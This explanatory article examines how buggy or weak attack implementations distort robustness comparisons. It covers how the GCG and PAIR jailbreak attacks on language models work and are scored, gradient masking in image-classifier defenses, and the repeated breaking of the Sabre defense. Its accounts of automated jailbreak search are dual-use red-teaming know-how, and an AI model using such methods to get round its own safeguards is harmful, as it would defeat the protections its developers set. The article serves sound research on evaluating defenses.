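# How errors in re-implemented attacks distort jailbreak robustness comparisons

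## How a weak attack makes a defense look strong

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as writing a phishing email. People wrote the early ones by hand as role-play scenarios, but researchers have since written programs that search for jailbreaks automatically. Given a harmful goal, the task in *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is to find a prompt for which a judge answers "true" after comparing the model's response with the goal. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another language model.

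A defense is anything meant to make jailbreaks fail. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls defenses model-level if they change the model's behavior through extra training or through standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. System-level defenses leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs.

The usual score for attacks and defenses alike is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a response that the judge counts as compliance. With $N$ requests, and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure,

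$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\text{response}_i, \text{request}_i).$$

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name "attack success rate" is slightly misleading, because the rate counts goals reached rather than individual attempts. An attack that fails 49 times on a request and then succeeds can still count as a full success.

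Researchers studying image classifiers encountered the same measurement problem earlier. In their setting, the attacker changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. They measure the defender's success rather than the attacker's, using robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A higher score is therefore better for the defender.

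### PGD, GCG and PAIR

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat it as a search for the worst image within reach. The attacker may change each pixel by at most some small amount $\varepsilon$, and wants to maximise the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. PGD computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, moves every pixel one step of size $\alpha$ that way, pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range, and repeats:

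$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi$ for the pulling back. The settings are $\varepsilon$, the step size, the number of steps and the number of random starting points. They matter a good deal. Ten steps of size $\varepsilon/20$, starting from the original image, cannot carry any pixel more than halfway to the edge of what the rules allow, however fragile the classifier is. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. (The attack still needs informative gradients, and some defenses hide them, a property known as gradient masking.)

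*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG appends a suffix of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, to the unchanged harmful request. It searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, on the theory that a model that starts this way will usually carry on. A token cannot be changed by a small amount as a pixel can, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. In each round, it lists the 256 most promising replacements at each of 20 positions, draws 512 candidate swaps at random from those lists, computes the actual loss for each candidate and keeps the best. Over 500 rounds, this takes 256,000 evaluations per request. With these settings and a separate suffix for each request, GCG reached an ASR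 of 99% on the open model Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. The loss depends on every token the model reads, including those in the chat template, which is the fixed text and control tokens that surround a user's message.

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), from *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), uses one language model to attack another and needs no gradients. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker model uses the whole exchange to write another prompt. The query budget depends on the number of parallel conversations and the number of attempts in each. The paper's experiments used 30 conversations of 3 attempts, or at most 90 queries to the target. The success rate also depends on the attacker model. Against Vicuna-13B,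 PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, and on 69% with GPT-3.5. Rerunning PAIR with a different attacker model therefore means running a somewhat different attack.

### An upper bound on robustness

A defense is only as robust as the best attack against it allows. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, the threat model being the statement of what an attacker knows and may do. Let $\alpha(a, D)$ be the true success rate of attack $a$ against defense $D$. The robustness of the defense is then

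$$R(D) = 1 - \max_{a \in A} \alpha(a, D).$$

Nobody can compute that maximum, because nobody can list every attack. A test tries one attack, or a handful. Since no attack beats the best one, any attack $a$ in $A$ gives

$$R(D) \le 1 - \alpha(a, D).$$

Testing a defense against an attack gives only an upper bound on its robustness. If the attack succeeds on 5% of requests, robustness is at most 95%, even if a better attack would succeed every time. The bound is too high by the difference between the success rates of the best available attack and the one used. An attack so broken that it never succeeds gives a bound of 100%, which holds for any defense, however weak.

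*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide for researchers who test image classifiers, describes the output of a good evaluation as an "upper bound of robustness". Similarly, *JailbreakBench* notes that prompts found by attacking an undefended model and then replayed against a defended one give only a "lower bound" on the worst-case attack success rate. Evaluators can tighten the bound by pooling several attacks request by request, as Carlini and colleagues advise. Two attacks that each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, with 10 in common, together succeed on 70.

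So far this concerns true success rates, whereas a paper reports what a judge counted. Chouldechova and colleagues write out the relation between the two. If TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measurement is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

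Measured and true rates are sure to agree, sampling noise aside, only if the judge makes no errors. The usable form of the bound therefore carries a condition:

$$R(D) \le 1 - \mathrm{ASR}(a, D) \quad \text{if } \mathrm{TPR}=1 \text{ and } \mathrm{FPR}=0.$$

Missed successes lower the measured ASR, which leaves the bound true but looser. False alarms raise it and can make the bound false. In *JailbreakBench*, the judge that agreed most often with human annotators flagged 11.6% of the responses they considered harmless. At that error rate, a defense that no attack could break would score an ASR of about 12%. Small test sets also add sampling noise. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests are compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 58%.

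### Four causes of distortion

Four things commonly push a measured ASR away from the rate that the best attack would achieve.

- An *implementation error* is code that does not do what the attack's description says. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one whitespace token can cut GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat by 28%.
- *Hyperparameter drift* means running an attack with settings that differ from those behind its published result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), new budgets for two attacks were enough to reverse an attack ranking.
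- A *non-adaptive attack* is one that nobody fitted to the defense under test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tuned their attacks to 12 defenses, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero, and got above 90% against most of them.
- *Different counting of success* leaves the attack alone and changes the tally. Mazeika and colleagues moved the ASR by up to 30% merely by changing how many tokens the target model wrote before a string-matching judge read the answer.

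A bug is sometimes hard to distinguish from a changed setting. An unfamiliar chat template, for example, could be either, depending on whether the attack's description specified a template.

Bugs, low budgets and generic attacks mostly lower the ASR, so the defense looks stronger than it is. Scoring errors can raise or lower it. For example, a judge that counts every non-refusal as useful harmful help makes the defense look weaker. Bugs can sometimes raise the ASR too. Beyer and colleagues report that widely used GCG code often fails to exclude control tokens from the search, so a "successful" suffix may contain tokens no user could send. Such an attack is outside the permitted set $A$, so its ASR gives no bound on the defense's robustness to attacks in $A$.

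Faulty attack code usually still runs, so the fault is easy to miss. Even someone who reads the outputs may see nothing wrong, because many whitespace characters vanish when software turns tokens back into readable text. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used language models to rebuild 30 published attacks. They added an automated line-by-line audit because, they report, small departures from the original prompt template or order of operations can change an attack's effect and still pass a trial run.

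### Where a weak baseline pays

A baseline attack is an existing attack that a paper runs for comparison or to test a defense. Researchers who propose a defense hope for a low attack success rate, and the number alone gives them no reason to look for a fault in the attack. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of correctable errors in how they are applied. They want researchers who have finished building a defense to try as hard as they can to break it. Default attack settings are not enough for this, because earlier researchers chose them for use against earlier defenses.

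A paper can also understate the robustness of rival defenses. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) corrects one line of code in Sabre, a published defense for image classifiers, and then breaks the defense. The Sabre paper had reported 30% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.3 for a rival classifier trained against PGD, when the correct figure was above 90%.

In a paper that proposes an attack, the same weakness in the baseline makes the new attack look better. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues between GCG and Generation Exploitation, which resamples a model's answers under many sampling settings. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the new method scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per request to choose from and GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try succeeds at least once in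 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the gap is little evidence of which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test in which GCG also gets 392 tries, drawn from the 500 suffixes it produces as it runs.

The evidence is less clear for the GCG baseline in the PAIR paper. Chao and colleagues ran the original GCG code with 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, and report an ASR of 2% for GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 4% for PAIR. Zou and colleagues had reported 56% for GCG on that model. The two papers used different test requests and different judges, so the gap does not prove that the baseline was faulty. But the judge alone seems unlikely to explain it. In the PAIR paper's own check, the judge missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators recognised, and that miss rate would have lowered GCG's ASR from 56% to only about 30%.

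Comparisons of how much compute attacks use have the same weakness. GCG needs 256,000 queries to the target per request, while PAIR needs at most 90. Beyer and colleagues instead count forward passes, the single runs of a network that produce one token each. By that count, a PAIR run of 60 queries takes about 60,000 passes for the attacker and target models together, roughly a quarter of GCG's total. They add that GCG reaches substantial success rates in far fewer than its default 500 steps, so papers that run it only at the default overstate how much compute it needs.

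### A hypothetical reversal

A weak attack can change how defenses rank if it understates ASR by a larger proportion for some than for others. Suppose the best possible attack succeeds on 60% of requests against defense A and 40% against defense B, so B is the better defense. An evaluator then re-implements the attack with a faulty chat template. The model behind A is sensitive to the template, so the attack retains only 30% of its successes there. The model behind B is less sensitive, and the attack retains 90%.

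| | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 60% | 40% |
| Share of successes that survive the fault | 30% | 90% |
| Measured ASR | 18% | 36% |
| Apparent robustness | 82% | 64% |
| True robustness | 40% | 60% |

The measured rates put A well ahead of B. If the fault had left 30% of the successes intact against both defenses, the evaluator would have measured 18% for A and 12% for B. Both defenses would have looked far too strong, but B would still have ranked first. With these true rates, the ranking reverses whenever the share of successes that survives against A is less than two thirds of the share that survives against B.

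Both upper bounds in the table are correct, since A's robustness is at most 82% and B's is at most 64%. The mistake is treating them as estimates when one bound is looser than the other. More data would not expose this mistake. With 100 requests per defense, the difference between 18 and 36 successes is about three standard errors, so the wrong ranking would be statistically significant.

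## Masked gradients in image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

The faulty template in that example is invented, but researchers have seen real attacks on image classifiers work against one defense and fail against another that was no more robust. This usually happened because of gradient masking, in which a defense makes the gradients that PGD follows unreliable without removing the small image changes that fool the classifier. An attacker who finds those changes another way can still fool it.

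In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) measured how common masked gradients were among defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine defenses that had no mathematical guarantee and claimed to withstand a white-box attacker, who knows the classifier's weights and how the defense works. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, within the threat model stated in each defense's paper.

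### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defense might round each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no gradient to follow. *Thermometer Encoding* (2018), by Buckman and colleagues, has the same effect because it turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients in differentiable code.

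Stochastic gradients come from defenses that use randomness when they classify, for instance by resizing the image by a random amount. The attacker computes a gradient for one random draw, and the defense then classifies with a different one.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long computation before classifying an image. Defense-GAN, for example, takes many steps of gradient descent to find the nearest image that a generative model can produce. The chain rule multiplies together a factor for each step, so the gradient can become too small or too large to be of much use to an attacker. A hundred factors of 0.5 come to about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 come to about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

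### Approximating the backward pass

A neural network computes its answer in a forward pass, from the image to the class scores. It computes gradients in a backward pass, from the loss back to the image, multiplying the derivatives of the layers on the way. If one layer has a derivative of zero, everything behind it gets zero as well. Athalye and colleagues got around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Against the rounding defense, it works like this:

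1. Run the image through the real defense, rounding included, and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient back as far as the rounded image.
3. Pretend that the derivative of the rounding step is 1, and pass the gradient through unchanged.
4. Move the original image one step in that direction, and start again.

With $g$ for the defense's preprocessing and $f$ for the classifier, the approximation at an image $\hat{x}$ is

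$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

This is reasonable because a defense that cleans up images usually returns something close to what it received. If $g(x) \approx x$, the derivative of $g$ should be close to 1. For a layer that changes its input a lot, the attacker uses a smooth function that resembles the layer. For example, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps in thermometer encoding with ramps.

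BPDA should use the substitute only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it in both passes, the attack became many times weaker against thermometer encoding and useless against another defense. The gradients are slightly wrong even when BPDA works, so it often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

Buckman and colleagues tested thermometer encoding with an attack they had built themselves and measured 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. BPDA reduced this to 0%. The perturbation limit was $\varepsilon = 0.031$, or 8 of the 255 brightness levels. Buckman and colleagues also combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on attacked images, and reported 80%. BPDA reduced this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The combination did worse because the classifier had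 trained against the weaker attack, which therefore lowered its actual robustness as well as inflating the reported figure.

### Averaging over random choices

For randomized defenses, Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attacker cannot know which transformation $t$ the defense will draw, and so looks for an image that fools the classifier on average over the distribution $T$ of transformations. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which the attacker can estimate from $k$ draws:

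$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

At every step, the attacker draws $k$ new transformations, computes a gradient for each, averages them and moves the image once. The new draws matter because an attack on a fixed set can overfit to it, as Athalye and colleagues found with random resizing and padding. Xie and colleagues, who proposed that defense, had tested it by attacking a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left an accuracy of 32.8%, and had dismissed a larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT took the accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

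The BPDA and EOT repairs can be combined. One of the transformations Guo and colleagues proposed rebuilds an image from randomly chosen patches of clean images, a process that is both random and non-differentiable. Attacking it with BPDA and EOT together reduced accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

Athalye and colleagues only partly broke Defense-GAN. They first searched over the inputs to the generative model instead of over pixels, which avoids the long chain of derivatives. The resulting adversarial images would beat a perfect version of the defense every time. But the real version only roughly finds the nearest image the model can generate, and its errors happened to undo the attack. A BPDA attack then succeeded on 45% of images.

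| Defense | Test images | Reported robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (moves images toward likelier ones) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet (varied photographs) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
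| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | over 95% | 55% |

The remaining two were a statistic for detecting adversarial images, where accuracy fell to 5%, and stochastic activation pruning, where it fell to 0%. The detector's developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had never meant it as a defense.

Of the four causes, the main one here is an attack that did not fit the defense, which made all of these defenses look stronger than they were. The defenses' developers had tried to test them well. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues estimate that evaluation took up about half of most of the defense papers. Before reporting their own results, they also checked that they could reproduce the original figures with the original, weaker attacks, which makes it less likely that they had built bad copies of the defenses.

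Two of the nine defenses, both forms of adversarial training, did not mask gradients, and their claims held. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The other defense kept 15% at half that limit, about what its own paper had claimed after testing it with a strong attack. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training as robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images.

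Some of the broken defenses had shown signs of masking in their own results. Images that fooled a separate, adversarially trained model cut the accuracy of adversarially trained thermometer encoding to 67%, while the white-box attack only cut it to 80%. An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Athalye and colleagues list this among five warning signs of masking. They add that the signs may not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a defense was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that some defenses that mask gradients show none of the five signs.

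### An error in the attackers' copy

One of the seven breaks, the attack on stochastic activation pruning, was itself faulty. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) proposed randomly switching off neurons, mostly those with weak activations, while a trained network classifies an image, and scaling up the rest. In each layer, the defense draws neurons at random with replacement and keeps those drawn at least once. It averages the output over several passes because a single pass is noisy.

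Athalye and colleagues left out the averaging when they re-implemented the defense, and their copy then lost accuracy on clean images. To get back to the published accuracy of about 83%, they set the number of draws to twice the width of the layer, where Dhillon and colleagues had recommended a number equal to the width. More draws switch off fewer neurons. If all activations were equal, the recommended setting would switch off about 37% of a layer and the doubled one about 14%. The network they attacked was therefore much closer to an undefended one.

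*Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrected the error. Carlini had written the faulty copy and took sole responsibility for it. With the recommended number of draws and an average over 100 passes, the 2018 attack no longer worked and the defense kept its claimed accuracy. Even after more than 10,000 steps, attempts to push images into a chosen wrong class succeeded less than half the time.

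Dhillon and Carlini found that images crafted against the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, which suggested that the defense was masking gradients. They then used BPDA, running the real defense in the forward pass and taking gradients from the undefended network in the backward pass. This cut accuracy to 0.1%. The defense was as weak as the 2018 paper had concluded, although that paper's experiment had not shown it.

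This implementation error was in the copy of the defense, not in the attack, and it made the defense look weaker. Dhillon and Carlini write that the need for an unusual setting should have exposed the error at the time. They found it only because both teams had released their code.

### Thirteen more defenses

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences, chosen to represent different ideas, and showed with existing techniques that every one was much less robust than claimed.

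The clearest case of too few attack steps is *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019), by Pang and colleagues. They trained several networks together to differ in the probabilities they give the wrong labels, so that an image that fools one network is less likely to fool the others. This design should not mask gradients. They tested it with PGD, among other attacks, using 10 steps of size $\varepsilon/10$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most a pixel may change from its original value. Ten such steps are just enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, but too few if the attack starts from a random point on the opposite side of that value.

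This may explain an oddity that Tramèr and colleagues noticed in the results. PGD, which starts from a random point, tended to do worse than an otherwise identical attack that starts from the original image. They took the authors' code and trained networks and strengthened the attack bit by bit, at $\varepsilon = 0.01$:

| Attack, each row building on the one above | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| As published, 10 steps | 48% |
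| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three tries per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the images that remain | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

The settings caused the fall. Nearly half of it came from the larger step size alone, which requires no extra computation. The final attack, which uses a different method, starts from a heavily distorted image that the classifier already misclassifies and works back toward the original, so it can succeed where PGD gets stuck.

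In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) developed automatic tests for failed attacks. They repeated the experiment on 100 images, using 100 steps, and accuracy under attack also fell from 48% to 0%. They add that Buckman and colleagues had tested thermometer encoding with only 7 steps of PGD. It is hard to say how much the number of steps mattered, because Athalye and colleagues also changed how they computed the gradient.

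Another defense, published by Pang and colleagues in 2020, withstood their own attack because the attack used a badly chosen loss. The defense's network maps each image $x$ to a point $g(x)$, and each class has a fixed center $\mu_i$ in the same space. The predicted class is the one whose center is nearest to $g(x)$. To attack the defense, Pang and colleagues treated the negative distances from $g(x)$ to the centers as class scores and ran PGD on cross-entropy, the usual classifier loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class.

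Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. A gap of 200 gives a wrong class a probability of about $e^{-200}$, or $10^{-87}$. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a wrong class's score equals that probability, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use to represent, so the computed gradient is zero.

Dividing the scores by a large constant helped a little, taking accuracy from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and minimized the distance to each wrong center in turn:

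$$L_i(x) = \lVert g(x) - \mu_i \rVert_2^2.$$

This left less than 0.5% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. The cause here was an attack not fitted to the defense. Pang and colleagues had trained the classifier with a modified loss but attacked it using the standard one, and their paper reports no adaptive attack.

In two of the other cases, the problem was in the code. Verma and Swami trained an ensemble whose combined outputs work like an error-correcting code, and reported 57% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and nearly 40% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The second figure cannot be right. With brightness running from 0 to 1, an attacker at that limit can turn every image the same flat gray, so no classifier can beat about 10% on ten equally common classes. The implementation passed its outputs through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. As with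 Sabre, a small change to the code was enough to break the defense. Removing the unstable operations and using a better-behaved loss reduced accuracy to below 20%, and repeated attempts at each wrong class brought it under 5%.

Hu and colleagues (2019) tested their detector with their own version of PGD instead of a library's, and it left out the sign function, which keeps every step at full size however small the gradient is. On a confident classifier, the cross-entropy gradient can be $10^{-5}$ or less, so without the sign function the attack barely changes the image. In the published results, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with another common loss. The two normally differ by a few points, so the gap was a hint of the error.

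Hu and colleagues replied that they had left the sign function out on purpose. Their paper never defined PGD, so whether this was an implementation error or a choice of settings depends on whether the usual definition or theirs applies. Either way, it made the detector look stronger. When Pintor and colleagues restored the sign function and raised the number of steps from 50 to 100, accuracy on one part of the detector fell from 77% to 1%. Tramèr and colleagues used a different attack on the full detector, which reduced accuracy to 0% with no detections.

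### Why adaptive attacks were not enough

Most of the thirteen papers reported an adaptive attack, although Tramèr and colleagues single out three that did not. Often, the reported attack had broken an earlier defense but was not reworked for the new one. ME-Net, for example, deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Its original evaluation used BPDA to get past the reconstruction, but did not average gradients over the random deletions. Averaging over 40 draws reduced the standard version's accuracy from 35% to 15% and the adversarially trained version's from 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

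Another defense, mixup inference, blends each input with random images. The original evaluation tried to account for this randomness by averaging finished adversarial images, but each came from an attack that had mostly failed. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the complete blending procedure, accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the model without the defense.

*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) probably has the most careful evaluation of the thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected its defense to hold. An ordinary classifier picks a class, and a separate detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. Yin and colleagues first tried a loss from earlier work, saw that the optimization got stuck, and designed a better one. Their attack changes the image until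 the classifier gets it wrong, then raises the highest score among the detectors for the wrong classes.

The flaw is in that last step. Suppose the classifier now misclassifies a cat as a dog, while the truck detector has the highest score. The attack uses its remaining perturbation to raise the truck detector's score, but the defense checks the dog detector's score and rejects the image. The attack was meant to be adaptive, yet even a perfect optimizer could maximize its loss and fail to evade the defense. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and, once the classifier predicted it, raised only that class's detector score. With the detectors set to reject 5% of clean images, this lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

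Extra complexity made such mistakes more likely. Hu and colleagues had also tried an adaptive attack, with a loss that summed four terms. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that one term dominated the others, and note that balancing even two can be difficult. They made their own attacks simpler than the originals in every case, partly because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. They advise against using these attacks as templates, since someone can always build a weak defense that stops any particular attack.

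A good adaptive attack can be quick to develop. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) documents breaking another defense two and a half hours after first opening the code, and reports that the attacks by Tramèr and colleagues took about as long. These attackers were specialists, though, and a defense's authors might need much longer.

Tramèr and colleagues contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses before publication and offered them code or adversarial images to check. Twelve teams replied and confirmed the results, and the thirteenth did not answer. Even where confirmed, the new figures are still upper bounds on robustness. For the defense by Yin and colleagues, part of the evidence that 11% is close to the true value is that doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more point.

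## SABRE: one defense broken four times by one-line changes

Researchers kept publishing defenses with faulty evaluations after 2020. Diallo and Patras (2024), in *Sabre*, proposed a filter that splits an input into frequencies, removes what looks like an attacker's noise and reconstructs the rest for the classifier. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), a leading computer-security conference, accepted the paper. The paper's main claim was that the filter cut the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11% when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8/255. For comparison, the adversarially trained classifier that Athalye and colleagues tested in 2018 got 53% of images wrong at about that limit.

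In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Nicholas Carlini broke Sabre and three revised versions of it, changing one line of code each time. Each version had a fault that made Sabre look stronger than it was.

### Impossible results in the published paper

Some of the published results could not have been right, whatever the code did. Sabre's reported accuracy on MNIST was 92.66% at a perturbation limit of 0.5. That is impossible for the same reason as the ensemble result of Verma and Swami: at that limit, an attacker can turn every image gray. Carlini and colleagues had spelled out this argument in their guide five years earlier. (In a blog post about the case, Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, gives the reported accuracy as "over 60%", which is also impossible.)

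Diallo and Patras also tested Sabre on speech commands, which are short recordings of spoken words. There they reported 83.57% accuracy without an attack and up to 95.68% under attack. An attacker is always free to change nothing. If $c(x)$ is 1 when the classifier labels $x$ correctly and 0 otherwise, then

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} c(x+\delta) \;\le\; c(x),$$

because $\delta = 0$ is one of the permitted changes. Averaged over a test set, this means that robust accuracy can never exceed accuracy on the same unmodified inputs.

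Diallo and Patras explained the increase by saying that their filter had removed noise from the inputs. Carlini replied that an attack that returns its input unchanged would be stronger than the ones they used. It would have left 83.57% accuracy, 12 points below the 95.68% left by the weakest attack in the paper. The filter may well remove noise, but the 95.68% still doesn't measure robustness.

IEEE S&P had accepted a similar paper before Sabre. Carlini describes a defense from the 2023 conference that reported an attack success rate of only about 30% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a limit of 1 already lets an attacker replace any image with any other. The paper also claimed robustness on handwritten digits against an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all of the digit.

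### An unnecessary gradient replacement

Impossible numbers show only that an attack failed. In Sabre's case, the reason was in the released code, which wrapped the filter in BPDA, a method that substitutes for a missing gradient. The filter already had a usable gradient, but the wrapper discarded it and passed the incoming gradient back unchanged, as if the filter did nothing.

A simplified case shows why this can hurt an attack. Suppose the filter were a fixed linear map $F$, and $f$ the classifier's loss. The correct gradient is

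$$\nabla_x f(Fx) = F^{\top}\, \nabla f(z)\big|_{z=Fx},$$

and the wrapper drops the factor $F^{\top}$. That factor tells the attacker which changes will survive the filter. Without it, the attack can spend much of its small pixel budget on frequencies that the filter is about to delete. Sabre's real filter adapts to its input, so the algebra is messier, but the attacker needs the same information.

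Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper and changed nothing else, and robust accuracy fell to 0%. The wrapper affects only the backward pass, so Sabre gave the same answer to every image with or without it. The wrapper therefore could not have protected Sabre from anyone who wrote their own attack.

This was an odd implementation error in the evaluation, because BPDA is a tool for getting around masked gradients and here it masked them. The attack would have looked up to date to a reviewer who checked only whether the paper had used BPDA.

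### A rounding step with a backward gradient

Carlini sent the result to Diallo and Patras, who replied that their first code release had been incomplete. Their new version rounded the brightness of each pixel, a step that the paper had not described. It rounded to one decimal place when the perturbation limit was below 0.08, and to a whole number when the limit was higher. At the usual limit of 0.3 for MNIST, every pixel became fully black or fully white. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, rounding left eleven possible brightness levels.

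A defense built this way must be given the attacker's limit in advance. It also changes with the limit, so a plot of its accuracy against distortion would combine results from different defenses.

The new code replaced ordinary rounding with a smooth approximation that supplied a gradient, but the gradient had the wrong sign. Brightening a pixel can raise its rounded value or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, so the substitute gradient should never be negative. With the wrong sign, the attack darkens pixels that it should brighten.

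This time the fix was to add a BPDA wrapper around the rounding function. The attack needed the wrapper there, but the revised code had left it out. Carlini notes that this is the reverse of the first bug, in which the original code used the wrapper where it did harm.

On MNIST, the repaired attack succeeded on 21% of images. That is far from a complete break, but rounding pixels to black or white is by itself a fairly good defense on MNIST, because most pixels are already close to one or the other. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot move one that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 across the midpoint, so only the gray pixels at the edges of the strokes can be flipped.

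*Feature Squeezing* (2017) had measured the effect of this kind of rounding alone. On MNIST, rounding to black and white raised a classifier's accuracy from 9% to 87% under an iterative gradient attack with a limit of about 0.3. The attack success rate was therefore 13% for rounding alone, compared with 21% for Sabre with rounding. Carlini concludes from this that the new version did worse than the baseline.

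The comparison is not quite fair to Sabre. The attack in *Feature Squeezing* did not account for the rounding and covered only 100 images, all of which the classifier had originally labeled correctly. An attack designed for the rounding step would probably have succeeded more than 13% of the time. There is no sign in these figures that Sabre's filter helped, though they do not prove that it made things worse.

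On CIFAR-10, rounding offers much less protection because photographs contain pixels of every brightness. With eleven levels, the boundaries between them are 0.1 apart. If brightness is spread evenly, about 63% of pixel values are within 0.031 of a boundary, the most an attacker may change them, and can be moved to a neighboring level. Each such move changes the classifier's input by 0.1, about three times the attacker's limit. *Feature Squeezing* found that rounding to 16 levels kept only 29% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even at a perturbation limit of 0.008. After Carlini's second attack, Diallo and Patras said that the fix needed another adjustment for CIFAR-10.

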